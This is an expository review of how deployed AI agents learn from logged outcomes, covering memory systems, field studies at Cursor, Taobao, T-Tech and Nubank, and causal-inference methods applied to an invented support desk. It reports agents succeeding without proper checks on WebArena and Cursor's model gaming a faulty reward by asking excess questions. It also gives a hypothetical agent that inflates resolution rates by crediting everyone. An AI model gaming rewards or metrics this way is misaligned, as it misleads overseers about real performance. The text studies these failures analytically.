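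The agent then read this lesson before three related tasks in which some repositories did pass, and it answered "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each. The advice was correct but didn't explain how to check the number of stars. The writer of the lesson could see the answer, so it didn't need to check, just as staff who can see the flag don't need to ask about an engineer.

In a later version, the writer couldn't see the answer directly, and the system no longer treated lucky successes as good examples. The new lesson was to open the user's projects, sort them by stars and verify the counts. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the three tasks. Because Song and colleagues made both changes at once, the case doesn't show which one mattered.

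They also measured how often agents succeeded without proper checking. A judge model flagged 412 of 7,937 successful WebArena runs, or about 5%. In 192 of those, the expected answer was or included "N/A", and the agent had given no final answer. Two people reviewed a sample and confirmed 86 of the 94 flagged runs on which they reached a clear verdict.

The GitLab agent had only a lesson that suggested an answer, whereas Nakayashiki's reader agents could see a log containing evidence against the worse tool. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with Nakayashiki's null result for lucky successes.

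Song and colleagues' memory system, Hippo, compares eight attempts at each task to try to separate luck from skill. In one WebArena comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 64.2% of the time without memory. Lessons drawn from each attempt separately lowered this to 61.3%, while lessons drawn from comparing attempts raised it to 70.1%. Both versions kept every lesson; the full system, which also replaces outdated ones, reached 72.9%.

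Repeated attempts at one task also keep its hidden facts the same. If the desk could replay one flagged customer's complaint many times, credits would succeed in 20% of attempts and refusals in 40%, so the comparison would correctly favour refusing. The agent still wouldn't know that the flag was the reason, so it might also refuse credits on unflagged accounts, where they help. Real support desks can't repeat a case, because the first reply changes what the customer knows and does next.

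Bad lessons may build up over time. On a sequence of 450 programming tasks, two other memory systems, one of them ReasoningBank, at first improved the agent's performance but later made it worse than it was with no memory. Song and colleagues suggest that misleading lessons may have spread from task to task, or that new entries may have crowded out useful old ones, but the decline alone doesn't show which happened.

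### Deleting a belief

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) let 13 agents explore a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned goal. Each agent was a coding assistant that controlled a body through text commands. Every hour the program reset the island and each agent's conversation, but the agents kept their files of past events and general knowledge.

One agent had recorded as a fact that it couldn't set down the island's rock. When it later tried again from a greater height, it succeeded, and it soon discovered that hard impacts involving the rock create extra building blocks. The note was nearly self-confirming, because an agent that trusted it had no reason to try again. Most agents rarely deleted anything from their files.

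Afterwards, the researchers gave the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest tower they could in a fixed time. Experienced agents generally did better than new ones. Removing an agent's notes on a technique made it worse at the task that needed that technique, while removing a false belief it had acquired on the island improved its performance.

The researchers changed the file and left the model alone, so this is more direct evidence that a written belief does harm than a correlation between bad notes and bad results would be. But they could check the agent's beliefs against the simulator. At the desk, somebody would first have to suspect that the rule about credits was wrong, and nothing in the log gives them a reason to.

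### Changing the question

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests memories without deleting them. It defines a false memory as one that leads to much worse results on a new task than on the tasks it came from. For example, what a self-driving system learned in the United States may be false in Britain.

Their method, FAME, keeps the memory fixed and changes the question. It measures the model's *hidden state*, the internal numbers it computes just before it answers. For a memory of *N* examples and a new question *q*′, the shift is

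(1/*N*) Σ [ *h*(memory without example *i*, then *q*′) − *h*(memory without example *i*, then question *i*) ],

where *h* is the hidden state and the sum runs over the examples. If the memory should still apply in the new situation, a shift beyond its usual range counts as a sign of false memory. If the agent should adapt, the sign is too small a shift in the expected direction.

Tran and colleagues tested memories made false by misleading correlations, changed surroundings and conflicting facts. FAME's scores had an AUROC of 76.2% to 96.7%. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen false memory above a sound one, so guessing would give 50%. Checking only the model's answers often missed false memories.

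FAME uses "counterfactual" in a narrow sense. It estimates how the model's state would differ if the model had received another question, rather than what a customer would have done after another decision. Someone must also choose the new question and know whether the agent's belief should change.

The method fits the desk best if the company sends the agent only unflagged accounts at first, so that a sound lesson in favour of credits becomes false when flagged accounts start to arrive. Only a tester who already knew about the flag would think to add it to a question and measure whether the model's state shifted.

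### Assigned outcomes, planted patterns and deleted beliefs

| What researchers change | What a difference in behaviour shows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome of an earlier run, by assignment | Lessons written from luck affect later choices | Whether lessons from a biased log do so too |
| The contents of memory, by planting patterns | Agents act on misleading patterns once stored | Whether agents would write these patterns themselves |
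| One belief, by deleting it | That belief affected performance | What led the agent to the belief, and how common such beliefs are |

A simulated desk could combine the three methods. Some agents would write lessons from cases that staff had decided using the flag, and others from cases decided by coin toss. New sessions with each set of lessons would then handle the same customers. Because credits have the same true effect in both sets of cases, any difference between the sessions beyond chance would come from how the decisions were made. Deleting the lessons would show how much of the difference depended on them.

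Even if a false lesson changed every decision, the loss would be only 2.5 points, and detecting a loss that small takes thousands of cases. Deleting the lesson also helps only if the agent then acts differently. If the model gives credits by default, deleting a false rule that favours credits would change nothing, and someone could wrongly conclude from the test that the rule was harmless.

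## Observation: what outcome data from deployed agents leave out

Researchers can replay a case or delete a belief from an agent's memory, but a company running a live agent has to learn from what its customers and staff happen to do. The table shows what five live systems record.

| System | Outcome recorded | Who produces it | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's coding model | Whether users keep an edit, and whether they complain in their next message | Programmers | Why they kept it or complained |
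| Chat agent at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site in China | Rating from 1 to 5, and repeat contact within seven days | Customers | The views of the 83% who give no rating |
| Support system at the technology company T-Tech | Whether staff accept or correct each proposed action | Support staff | The reason for a correction |
| Support agents at the bank Nubank | Customer satisfaction, and whether the case ended without staff | Customers and the bank's software | How the agent would have done on the cases it passed to staff |
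| A share-trading system built with AI agents | Profit or loss | The stock market | Which version or part of the system caused the result |

### Rewards from programmers' reactions

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor A/B tested their coding model, Composer, by giving different users different versions and comparing the results. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures. Waiting times also fell by 10.3%, so some users may have complained less because the model answered faster. A programmer may also keep a bad edit because she hasn't tested it.

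Hidden confounding is less of a worry here than in the invented broadband desk example, because Cursor trains each version mostly on data from that same version. As long as training uses everything the model saw, facts it couldn't see, such as a programmer's private plans, only add noise to the reward.

Composer's two known failures, broken commands and too many clarifying questions, had other causes. The broken commands came from a fault in what Cursor recorded. Suppose the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time. A serious attempt then gets an average reward of −0.6, while a broken command gets no penalty because the example is left out of training. Penalties make serious attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, broken commands can become more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping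 those examples and penalising them.

The model asked too many questions because of a fault in Cursor's reward, part of which depended on the edits the model made. The model edited less and less often until Cursor changed the reward.

The share of edits that users keep could have hidden this problem. Suppose users keep 90% of edits on 60 easy requests and 60% of edits on 40 risky ones, for a total of 78 out of 100. If the model instead answers half of the risky requests with a question, it makes only 80 edits, and users keep 66 of them. The share rises from 78% to 82.5%, although the model has done less useful work.

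Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so each trick becomes, in effect, a bug report. The two failures give this argument little support. Cursor threw away the examples with broken commands, so users' reactions to them couldn't correct the model. Cursor credits its own monitoring with catching the excess of questions and doesn't explain how it found the broken commands. Users may have complained about both, but the post doesn't mention it.

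The argument also applies only to faults that users can notice. At the invented desk, a customer with a flagged account gets a credit and a friendly reply, but her line stays broken. She can't know that the credit removed her from the repair queue, so her next complaint will be about the line rather than the credit.

Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. But when users give only one judgment on a long task, it is harder to tell which steps led to it.

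### A field experiment on 680,676 chats

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that talked directly to Taobao's customers. The company randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise the agent and 345 to work without it. The trial ran from 15 to 31 August 2024, and the researchers also used data from the two weeks before it.

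The agent could take only standard requests, which made up 39,432 of the 680,676 chats, or 5.8%. Workers in both groups handled all non-standard requests themselves. Supervisors could take over a chat at any time. Two monitoring programs also handed chats to them, one when a customer seemed frustrated and the other when a request was beyond the agent's abilities.

Workers were randomly assigned to supervise the agent or not, so comparing the two groups is a fair test of introducing it. Chats became 3.2% shorter overall. Chats about standard requests became 16.8% shorter, but their average rating fell by 0.41 on the five-point scale. Ratings for non-standard requests rose by 0.09, possibly because supervisors switched away from those chats less often than before.

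The effect on repeat contact is less certain. For standard requests, the estimated rise was 2.3 percentage points (95% interval about −0.6 to +5.2). When the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the estimate was 2.5 points and statistically significant. At the invented desk, giving everyone a credit and refusing everyone also differ by 2.5 points.

### Chats that staff took over

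Wang and colleagues then asked when human help works. For each chat that the agent had started, they found a match that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish. The two chats had similar customers, first messages and types of problem, and the workers had similar records. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches.

| Why a worker took over | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
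|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request was beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| A program detected frustration | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

The durations here differ from those in the paper because the paper treats changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. In the table, these are converted to actual percentage changes. The same conversion changes the 16.8% above to 15.5%.

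The effect of human help is the difference between how a chat ends with help and how the same chat would have ended without it. The data don't show this difference for chats in which a program detected frustration, because the program handed all of them to a worker and the agent never carried on alone. They therefore don't establish the conclusion that one of the researchers, Lauren Lu, draws in a quote in the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, that staff can rescue a chat after a technical failure but not after a customer gets angry.

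The matched chats don't fill this gap, because they resemble the agent's chats only at the start. In all 954 chats in the second row, the customer seemed frustrated later on, but many customers in the matched chats may have stayed calm.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 8% of customers get angry no matter who handles their chat. Angry customers give a rating of 2, and the rest give 3.7. The matched chats then average about 3.56, so the chats with angry customers score 1.56 points lower, even though neither the agent nor the worker made any difference. The real drop of 0.93 may therefore combine the effects of the agent's mistakes, the worker's help and anger that would have arisen anyway.

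Selection also affects the chats that workers chose to take over. Wang and colleagues warn that workers may pick unusually difficult ones, so the researchers matched chats before comparing them. But they could match only on recorded facts from before the chat or from its first message. Alibaba's records don't show whether a worker stepped in because of a technical problem or an unhappy customer.

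The last row is harder to explain by selection. The monitoring programs had already removed the chats in which they detected frustration, which should have raised the average rating of the rest. Ratings still fell by 0.86, while repeat contact hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated, even though it solved their problems about as often.

Workers who took over a chat after a program detected frustration sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 when they took over after a technical failure. They also asked fewer questions and offered weaker solutions. The researchers suggest that workers try less hard when they expect to fail. But the takeovers prompted by frustration also came later in the chat, when there may have been less left to say.

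The paper concludes that early intervention is essential, but workers who step in early may be choosing chats that are still easy to save. Taobao could test this by randomly varying how soon the program hands a frustrated customer to a worker.

An agent that learned from these records might write a lesson not to pass frustrated customers to staff, because those chats ended worst. That lesson would be wrong if staff had made those chats end slightly better than they otherwise would have.

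### What a correction reveals

At T-Tech, Borovkov and colleagues used staff responses to their model's proposals to decide when the system should act alone. They trained a second model, the *critic*, on those responses to estimate the chance that staff would accept a proposal. The system carries out an important action, such as sending a message, only if the estimate is above a threshold. Otherwise it *abstains* and leaves the decision to staff. The researchers set the threshold so that staff would accept a target share, such as 90%, of the actions that the critic approved.

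In a seven-day A/B test with about 15,500 customers in each group, staff time per customer fell 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds. The system completed 45% of sessions without staff. Reviewers scored samples of conversations without knowing which group they came from and found no significant difference in quality.

A correction shows what staff preferred, but not why. To find out why, the researchers examined 9,370 rejected proposals from four days. People read a sample of 100 from each of seven groups, and the researchers used these samples to estimate the share of rejections due to each cause.

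| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| The model made a mistake | 43.2% |
| The proposal was acceptable, but the operator preferred something else | 37.2% |
| The system lacked a fact or an ability | 6.9% |
| Other | 12.7% |

The 6.9% includes cases that depended on a customer's photo, the result of a phone call, or news of an incident that staff had heard elsewhere. Missing information may also explain some of the mistakes. Borovkov and colleagues estimate that up to 26% of all rejections could result from how their software assembled and shortened the model's input, which sometimes removed important messages. Missing information could therefore be involved in up to a third of rejections.

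Even that figure could be too low, because the reviewers worked from session records. If an operator relied on something missing from them, a reviewer could easily mistake her correction for a personal preference. At the invented desk, a refused credit on a flagged account would look like a personal preference to anyone who couldn't see the flag.

The critic can still help when nobody knows the cause. Suppose the desk's agent proposes a credit in all 10,000 cases and staff decide as they always have, rejecting 3,400 proposals, 2,700 of them on flagged accounts. If the critic has only the agent's information, it estimates a 66% chance of acceptance in every case. With a 90% threshold, it would leave every case to staff, and the desk's success rate would stay at 70.55%. With a 60% threshold, it would approve every credit, and the success rate would fall to 65.5%.

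A strict critic can detect that staff treat similar-looking cases differently, and it can stop the agent from guessing. But it doesn't help if staff are missing the same fact as the agent. Nobody at the desk knew about the customer's abandoned phone call, so no correction could reflect it.

Adding 40,000 corrections to 170,000 ordinary training examples raised the model's accuracy on previously rejected cases from 14.9% to 25.7%. It still failed to match the operator's choice in three-quarters of these cases, either because it lacked information or because more than one answer was acceptable. The records can't show what the rejected action would have led to, because the operator did something else.

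Borovkov and colleagues recommend asking operators for standard reason codes or graded judgements. A code for "I used information the agent doesn't have" would let a company count such cases directly. If operators also named the information, developers could give the agent access to it.

### The gap between outcome and diagnosis

In *OOM-RL II*, Liu and Chen (2026) use the term *outcome-diagnosis gap* for the difference between what an outcome establishes and the strongest causal explanation the evidence supports. Their subtitle, *Reality Is an Oracle, Not a Debugger*, contrasts an oracle, by which they mean an outside source of real results, with a debugger, which helps a programmer find the fault.

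The example is a system that trades Chinese shares. AI agents made most of the changes to its code, and a person directed them and approved the results. The table compares the system's trading account with a broad share index.

| Period | Account | Index |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to February 2026 | +13.2% | +1.5% |
| March to June 2026 | −14.8% | +5.7% |
| July to September 2026 | +15.2% | −12.5% |
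| Whole year | +11.1% | −6.1% |

Between March and June, the developers changed how the system loaded and combined predictions, and their notes report that its models were retrained. The operator also sometimes bought different shares from those the system recommended. The surviving records don't link each recommendation to the version that produced it, so Liu and Chen can't tell whether a sound model lost money in a bad market and recovered when the market changed, or whether the system that recovered was different from the one that had lost money.

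The researchers tested simpler explanations for the loss, including too much trading. If that were the cause, keeping the shares held on 2 March should have done better. In their simulation, keeping those shares lost 16.7%, while following the actual trades lost 15.5%. When the simulation started from April's holdings instead, keeping the shares did better than trading, so the test doesn't settle how much the system should have traded.

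Liu and Chen distinguish four levels of claim. For the invented desk, they would look like this:

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The customer wrote again after twelve days | The log |
| Comparison | Refused customers come back more often than credited ones | Outcomes for both groups over the same period |
| Location | 92% of the refused customers who came back had flagged accounts | The flag, joined to the log |
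| Cause | Giving everyone a credit would lower success by 2.5 points | Random assignment, or the flag plus assumptions about how staff decide |

Better record-keeping helps with the first three levels but isn't enough for the fourth. A company might know exactly which version of an agent refused a customer a credit and what information the agent had, and still not know whether she would have come back if she had received the credit.

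Companies still need to record which version of the agent acted, especially if the agent changes quickly. Cursor gets most of its feedback within an hour, so it can usually match a reaction to the version that caused it. If a support desk released a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, an outcome that took 30 days to record would arrive 144 versions later.

Liu and Chen studied only one system, their own, and chose the periods after seeing the results. They also propose a way to link each action to the version that produced it, but they haven't tested whether this makes faults easier to diagnose.

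### How support metrics can mislead

Support companies often track how many cases end without going to staff and how satisfied customers are. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank measures both. Its self-service rate is the share of support needs the company resolves without passing them to staff. Its satisfaction score comes from a question asked right after a conversation about how likely the customer is to recommend the service.

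Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise satisfaction by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers to staff, which lowers the self-service rate. Nubank scores its agents and staff separately, so transferring an unhappy customer can improve the agent's score without improving service. These transfers also make comparisons between agents and staff unfair, because staff receive the harder cases.

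In A/B tests, Nubank's card-delivery agent raised satisfaction by 37 points and self-service by 29 points compared with earlier versions. Some of the new versions detected frustrated customers and passed them on sooner, which may explain part of the gain in satisfaction. But the rise in self-service means the agent also resolved more cases itself. For another agent, satisfaction rose by 12.3 points while self-service fell by 1.5, which Nubank attributes to temporary failures of requests to the language model. The self-service rate alone would not have distinguished those failures from bad answers.

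**Resolution rates.** T-Tech's system counts a session as automated if the customer doesn't reply within a time limit when it is her turn. If she writes later, her message starts a new session. A customer who leaves in frustration therefore counts the same as one who got what she needed. Staff time per customer is harder to distort, because a customer who returns during the test and needs staff adds to the total.

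At the hypothetical support desk, giving a customer a credit closes the ticket. An agent that gave everyone a credit could therefore close every case without staff and report a 100% resolution rate, even though only 65.5% of its customers would go 30 days without contacting the desk again.

A repeat-contact rate depends partly on how long the company waits to see whether a customer writes again. The customer in the outage example wrote again after twelve days. Her case would count as a success under the 48-hour limit that Stoianov's group used at the bank and under Taobao's seven-day limit, but as a failure under the desk's 30-day limit.

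The invented figures show how much customers who give up can distort this measure. If the desk gives everyone a credit, 34.5% of customers would normally come back. Suppose a quarter of those customers don't, because the agent is too tiresome to deal with. Recorded repeat contact then falls to 25.9%, and the apparent success rate rises to 74.1%, higher than the staff's 70.55%, although nobody has repaired any more lines.

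The measure can also make good service look bad. If the desk asked customers to write back to confirm that the fault was fixed, repeat contact would rise even when every repair succeeded.

Customers who give up improve both the resolution and repeat-contact figures, so tracking the two together doesn't reveal them. To find them, a company would need evidence from outside its case records, for example from phone calls to a random sample of customers who never wrote back.

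## Logs, bounds and randomised trials: estimating an action's effect

The staff's log alone doesn't identify the effect of a credit at the invented broadband desk, so a precise estimate requires something more, such as an assumption, another record or an experiment. The table shows what each method adds and the result it would give. The true effect of giving everyone a credit instead of no one is −2.5 percentage points.

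| Method | What it adds to the log | Effect it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Worst and best cases | Nothing | Between −28 and +72 points |
| Sensitivity analysis | A limit on how strongly the hidden flag influences staff | Between −25 and +70 points with the right limit |
| Proxies | Two imperfect traces of the flag | −2.5 points, if strict conditions hold |
| Intended actions | What staff were about to do, and random assignment | About +4 points where staff would give a credit, −15 where they would refuse |
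| Random assignment | About 11,200 new cases, half with a credit | −2.5 points, give or take 1.7 |

### Filling in the outcomes nobody saw

In the staff's log of 10,000 cases, 6,600 customers got a credit and 5,415 of them succeeded. The other 3,400 got none, and 1,640 of them succeeded. Nobody knows how many of the 3,400 would have succeeded with a credit. It could be anywhere from none to all of them. The same is true of how many of the 6,600 would have succeeded if staff had refused them a credit.

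| Policy | Known successes | Unknown outcomes | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for everyone | 5,415 | 3,400 | 54.2% | 88.2% |
| Credit for no one | 1,640 | 6,600 | 16.4% | 82.4% |

The effect could be as low as −28 points, if credits do as badly as possible and refusals do as well as possible, or as high as +72 points in the opposite case. This range includes both serious harm and large benefits. The economist Charles Manski developed such bounds in 1990, and Namkoong and colleagues call them too conservative to show which action is better. With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, the range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, however long the log is.

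Other data can narrow the range. If the agent has since given everyone a credit, the company knows that credits succeed 65.5% of the time, and the range shrinks to between −17 and +49 points. If the company also assumes that staff were right, on average, to credit the customers they did, the lower end rises to −5, but the range still includes zero, so the company can't tell whether credits help.

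An agent can still act by assuming the worst case. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim train game-playing programs on recordings of an expert who sees more of the screen than the programs do. When the expert's action differs from the one being evaluated, their method assumes that the evaluated action would have earned the lowest possible reward and led to the worst possible next situation.

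In Pong, Li and colleagues hid the opponent and the score from the learner. The expert tended to hit the ball to the centre when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better than they were. Standard learners never found an effective way to play. The cautious learner learned to place the ball in the corners, where the opponent couldn't return it, and did about as well as the expert. Li and colleagues report that it beat the standard learners in every game they tested where the hidden part of the screen confounded the data.

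At the desk, the same rule would compare worst cases of 54.2% and 16.4% and give everyone a credit, which is the wrong choice. An action's worst case is its logged success rate multiplied by the share of cases in which staff took it, so the rule favours whatever staff did most often. Some Pong shots work well even when the agent can't see where the opponent is, but neither action at the desk suits both kinds of account.

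### Limiting the influence of the flag

*Sensitivity analysis* asks how the answer changes as the hidden variable's assumed influence grows. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, use a common version, the marginal sensitivity model. It works with odds, meaning the probability of an action divided by the probability of not taking it. The limit Γ (gamma) is a number of at least 1 such that

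1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given *X*) ÷ (odds of the action given *X* and *U*) ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, the hidden variable does not influence the action. At the desk, the overall odds of a credit are 66 to 34, or 1.94. The odds are 9 for unflagged accounts, which is the overall odds multiplied by 4.6, and 1/9 for flagged accounts, which is the overall odds divided by 17.5. Γ must therefore be about 17.5 to cover both groups.

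If Γ is 2, Bayes' rule implies that no type of customer is more than twice as common in one group, credited or refused, as in the other. Of the credited customers, 18.0% came back, so at most 35.9% of the refused customers would have come back if credited. Crediting everyone would therefore succeed at least 75.9% of the time. Of the refused customers, 51.8% came back, so at least 25.9% of the credited customers would have come back if refused. Refusing everyone would therefore succeed at most 65.3% of the time, which makes the credit's effect at least +10.6 points.

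| Assumed Γ | Range for the effect of a credit |
|---|---|
| 1 | +33.8 points exactly |
| 2 | +10.6 to +52.8 |
| 3 | −1.2 to +59.1 |
| 17.5 | −24.7 to +69.6 |
| No limit | −28.3 to +71.8 |

The range first includes zero at a Γ of about 2.9, the ratio of the two failure rates (51.8% and 18.0%). A hidden influence would have to be at least that strong to overturn the apparent benefit, but the log can't show whether the real influence is. The company could measure how much a recorded fact, such as the type of contract, shifts the odds of a credit, and assume that nothing hidden matters more. That assumption would probably be wrong at the desk, because the flag is the main thing staff look at.

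Hess and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst case within the limit. They derive a formula for that worst case, which an older method by Kallus and Zhou found by numerical search. In simulations, they set the true Γ and gave both methods its value. The table shows how much each policy improved on choosing at random, so higher is better.

| True Γ | Standard method that ignores hidden variables | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
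|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Caution made the results slightly worse when confounding was weak. When confounding was strong, the new method kept more of the benefit than the standard method, though its gain also fell by almost three-quarters. With a true Γ of 7, it beat the standard method at assumed values of Γ as high as 100.

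The researchers also used data from a randomised trial of four stroke treatments. They removed 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then deleted the blood pressure column. Their method did best with a Γ of 24 and worse than usual with very small values. They could see this because they could check the results against the original trial, which a company with only a log can't do.

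At the desk, this approach would give everyone a credit even with the correct Γ, because the worst cases are 55.7% for credits and 18.2% for refusals. Hess and colleagues also describe a version that changes an existing policy only if the change is an improvement even in the worst case. That version would keep whichever rule the desk already had.

The ranges widen further if hidden information affects several decisions in a row. Namkoong's group found that even negligible confounding made the bounds from a simple calculation almost useless. When they assumed that hidden information affected only one decision and used a more careful calculation, they obtained informative bounds in simulations of sepsis treatment and support for autistic children.

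### Leaving the case to staff

The desk can also leave cases to staff, who succeed in 70.55% of cases according to the log. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) uses a limit Γ to decide which cases an algorithm should handle and which it should leave to people. The paper mentions customer service, where staff may base compensation on the emotion in a caller's voice, which an old computer system doesn't record.

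In the paper's worked example, a hidden fact is true in half of all cases. Action 1 is worth 2 points when the fact is true, action 0 is worth 1 point when it is false, and either is otherwise worth nothing. (The paper counts losses, so the signs here are reversed.) People see the fact and choose the better action 80% of the time, for an average of 1.2 points. An algorithm that always took action 1 would average 1.0, but it would seem better than the people because action 1 averages 1.6 in their records. With the correct Γ of 4, the worst case for action 1 is exactly 1.0, which is below the people's 1.2, so the method leaves the decision to them.

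The method would also work at the desk if the company chose a large enough Γ. With a Γ of 2, the worst-case success rate for giving everyone a credit is 75.9%, so the agent would wrongly replace the staff. With a Γ above 2.9, the worst case drops below the staff's 70.55%, and the staff keep the cases. Keeping them is the right decision even though the company still doesn't know whether credits help, because no agent without the flag can do better than 68.0%. But staff time costs money, and the staff prevent only about 2.5 more repeat contacts per 100 cases than refusing everyone would. Gao and Yin include such a cost in their calculation.

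They tested the method on simulated data, loan applications, stroke treatment and the labelling of scientific sentences. It usually did better than people alone or an algorithm alone when Γ was about right. It did better still when it could send each case to a particular person, with a separate Γ for each person. In the loan and stroke tests, the researchers simulated the experts and gave them useful hidden information. Only the labelling test used real human responses, and the researchers created its confounding by deleting some of the data.

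### Two traces of the flag

A hidden variable often leaves traces in other records. With two suitable traces, an analyst can sometimes estimate an action's effect without observing the variable. Statisticians call this method proximal causal inference.

Suppose the desk finds two more facts in its systems. Modems restarted overnight on 80% of flagged accounts and 20% of unflagged ones (38% of all accounts). Customers mention noise on the line on 50% of flagged accounts and 10% of unflagged ones. Neither fact shows for certain whether an account is flagged.

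| Group | Cases | Modem restarts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, mentions noise | 780 | 31.5% | 72.5% |
| Credit, no mention | 5,820 | 21.5% | 83.3% |
| No credit, mentions noise | 1,420 | 77.0% | 42.0% |
| No credit, no mention | 1,980 | 60.9% | 52.7% |

Among customers given a credit, the success rate is 1.08 points lower for each extra point in the restart rate, because both rates depend on the share of accounts with the flag. The relationship is linear, and extending the line to 38% restarts, the rate among all accounts, gives 65.5%, the true success rate if everyone got a credit. For refusals, the corresponding figure is 0.67 points, and the line gives 68.0%. Subtracting this from 65.5% gives the correct effect of a credit, −2.5 points.

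The calculation works only under conditions that the log can't fully check:

- Restarts must have no connection with credits or with mentions of noise except through the flag. Staff who could see the restarts and acted on them would break this condition.
- Customers who mention noise must be no more or less likely to come back than others with the same kind of account and the same action.
- Both traces must carry information about the flag, and they must have at least as many possible values as the hidden variable. Two yes-or-no traces can't stand in for a flag with five levels of severity.

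Real support data rarely meet all three conditions. People who describe their problem in detail may also be more persistent. If the success rate were 5 points lower for people who mention noise, whatever the account or action, the method would estimate the effect at −17.8 points, although the true effect would still be −2.5. Even when the conditions hold, extending the lines magnifies chance errors. With 10,000 cases, the margin of error would be roughly 10 points either side, compared with less than 2 if a coin toss decided the action.

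### What staff were about to do

Staff look at the flag before they decide, so their decisions also give information about it. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows how to use that information, with a dishonest casino as the example.

The casino has two slot machines, whose lights sometimes blink. Which machine a gambler prefers depends entirely on whether she is drunk and whether a machine is blinking, though she doesn't know this. The machines detect both, and the one she prefers pays out less often. Gamblers who choose freely win 15% of the time on either machine. When inspectors assign people to machines at random, both machines pay out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. Standard learning algorithms can't find a better machine because both have the same average payout.

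But a gambler who is about to play one machine and switches to the other wins 45% of the time. Her intention carries information about the hidden facts. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose stopping people just before they act, recording what they intended to do, and then assigning the action at random. They recommend choosing the action *a* with the highest E[*Y* | do(*A* = *a*), intended action], in the notation used earlier.

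At the desk, a member of staff would enter her decision before the computer tossed a coin.

| Staff intended to | Share of cases | Success with credit | Success without credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a credit | 66% | 82.0% | 78.2% |
| Refuse | 34% | 33.4% | 48.2% |

Here people's intentions are good, so the best rule is to follow them. The staff's log already contains two of the four rates, because staff did what they intended. With an ordinary randomised trial, an analyst can work out the other two by subtraction, just as one could work out the 33.4% once the agent had given everyone a credit.

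An agent can use intentions only if someone who sees the flag states one in every new case, so this approach saves little staff time. The agent's own first choice can't replace that person's intention, because the agent has never seen the flag. Intentions also contain only part of what staff know. Following them succeeds in 70.55% of cases, while an agent that could read the flag directly could succeed in 71.5%.

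### How many cases a trial needs

Random assignment needs no theory about the flag, but it does need many cases. Trials commonly aim for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

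With success rates of 65.5% and 68.0%, the desk needs about 5,600 cases per group, or 11,200 in all. If it gives credits as usual and withholds them from a random 5% of customers, it needs about 58,000 cases, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 2,900 that get no credit.

The test needs far fewer customers if someone can join the flag to the results afterwards. Credits change success by 20 points on flagged accounts and 5 points on unflagged ones, so about 80 flagged and 900 unflagged customers per group would be enough to detect the two effects. Without the flag, the harm and the benefit partly cancel, leaving a small average effect that is hard to measure.

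### Harm, interference and drift

A trial gives some customers worse treatment. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2020) warn in *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* that wrong decisions during A/B tests can do irreversible damage to users' experience. Staff at the desk who can see the flag would know that a randomly assigned credit may leave a particular customer without a repair. The company could exclude flagged accounts from the trial, but the agent would then learn about credits only for unflagged accounts.

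Withholding credits from only 5% of customers can do more harm than an even split. If credits are harmful, the even split causes about 140 extra repeat contacts before the company has its answer, while the 5% design causes about 1,400 because it keeps giving credits to almost everyone for much longer. The 5% design would protect more people if refusals were the harmful action, but nobody knows which action is harmful before the trial.

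A trial also usually assumes that the action in one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. Ye and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It may be false at the desk because customers share engineers. Each credit on a flagged account removes a job from the repair queue, so the refused customers get their visits sooner. Suppose this raises success on refused flagged accounts from 40% to 50% during an evenly split trial. Refusals would then succeed 71.0% of the time, and credits would look 5.5 points worse than refusals. Once the desk refused everyone, the queue would fill again and the difference would return to 2.5 points. Assigning whole regions to one policy or the other would reduce this *interference* but would need more cases.

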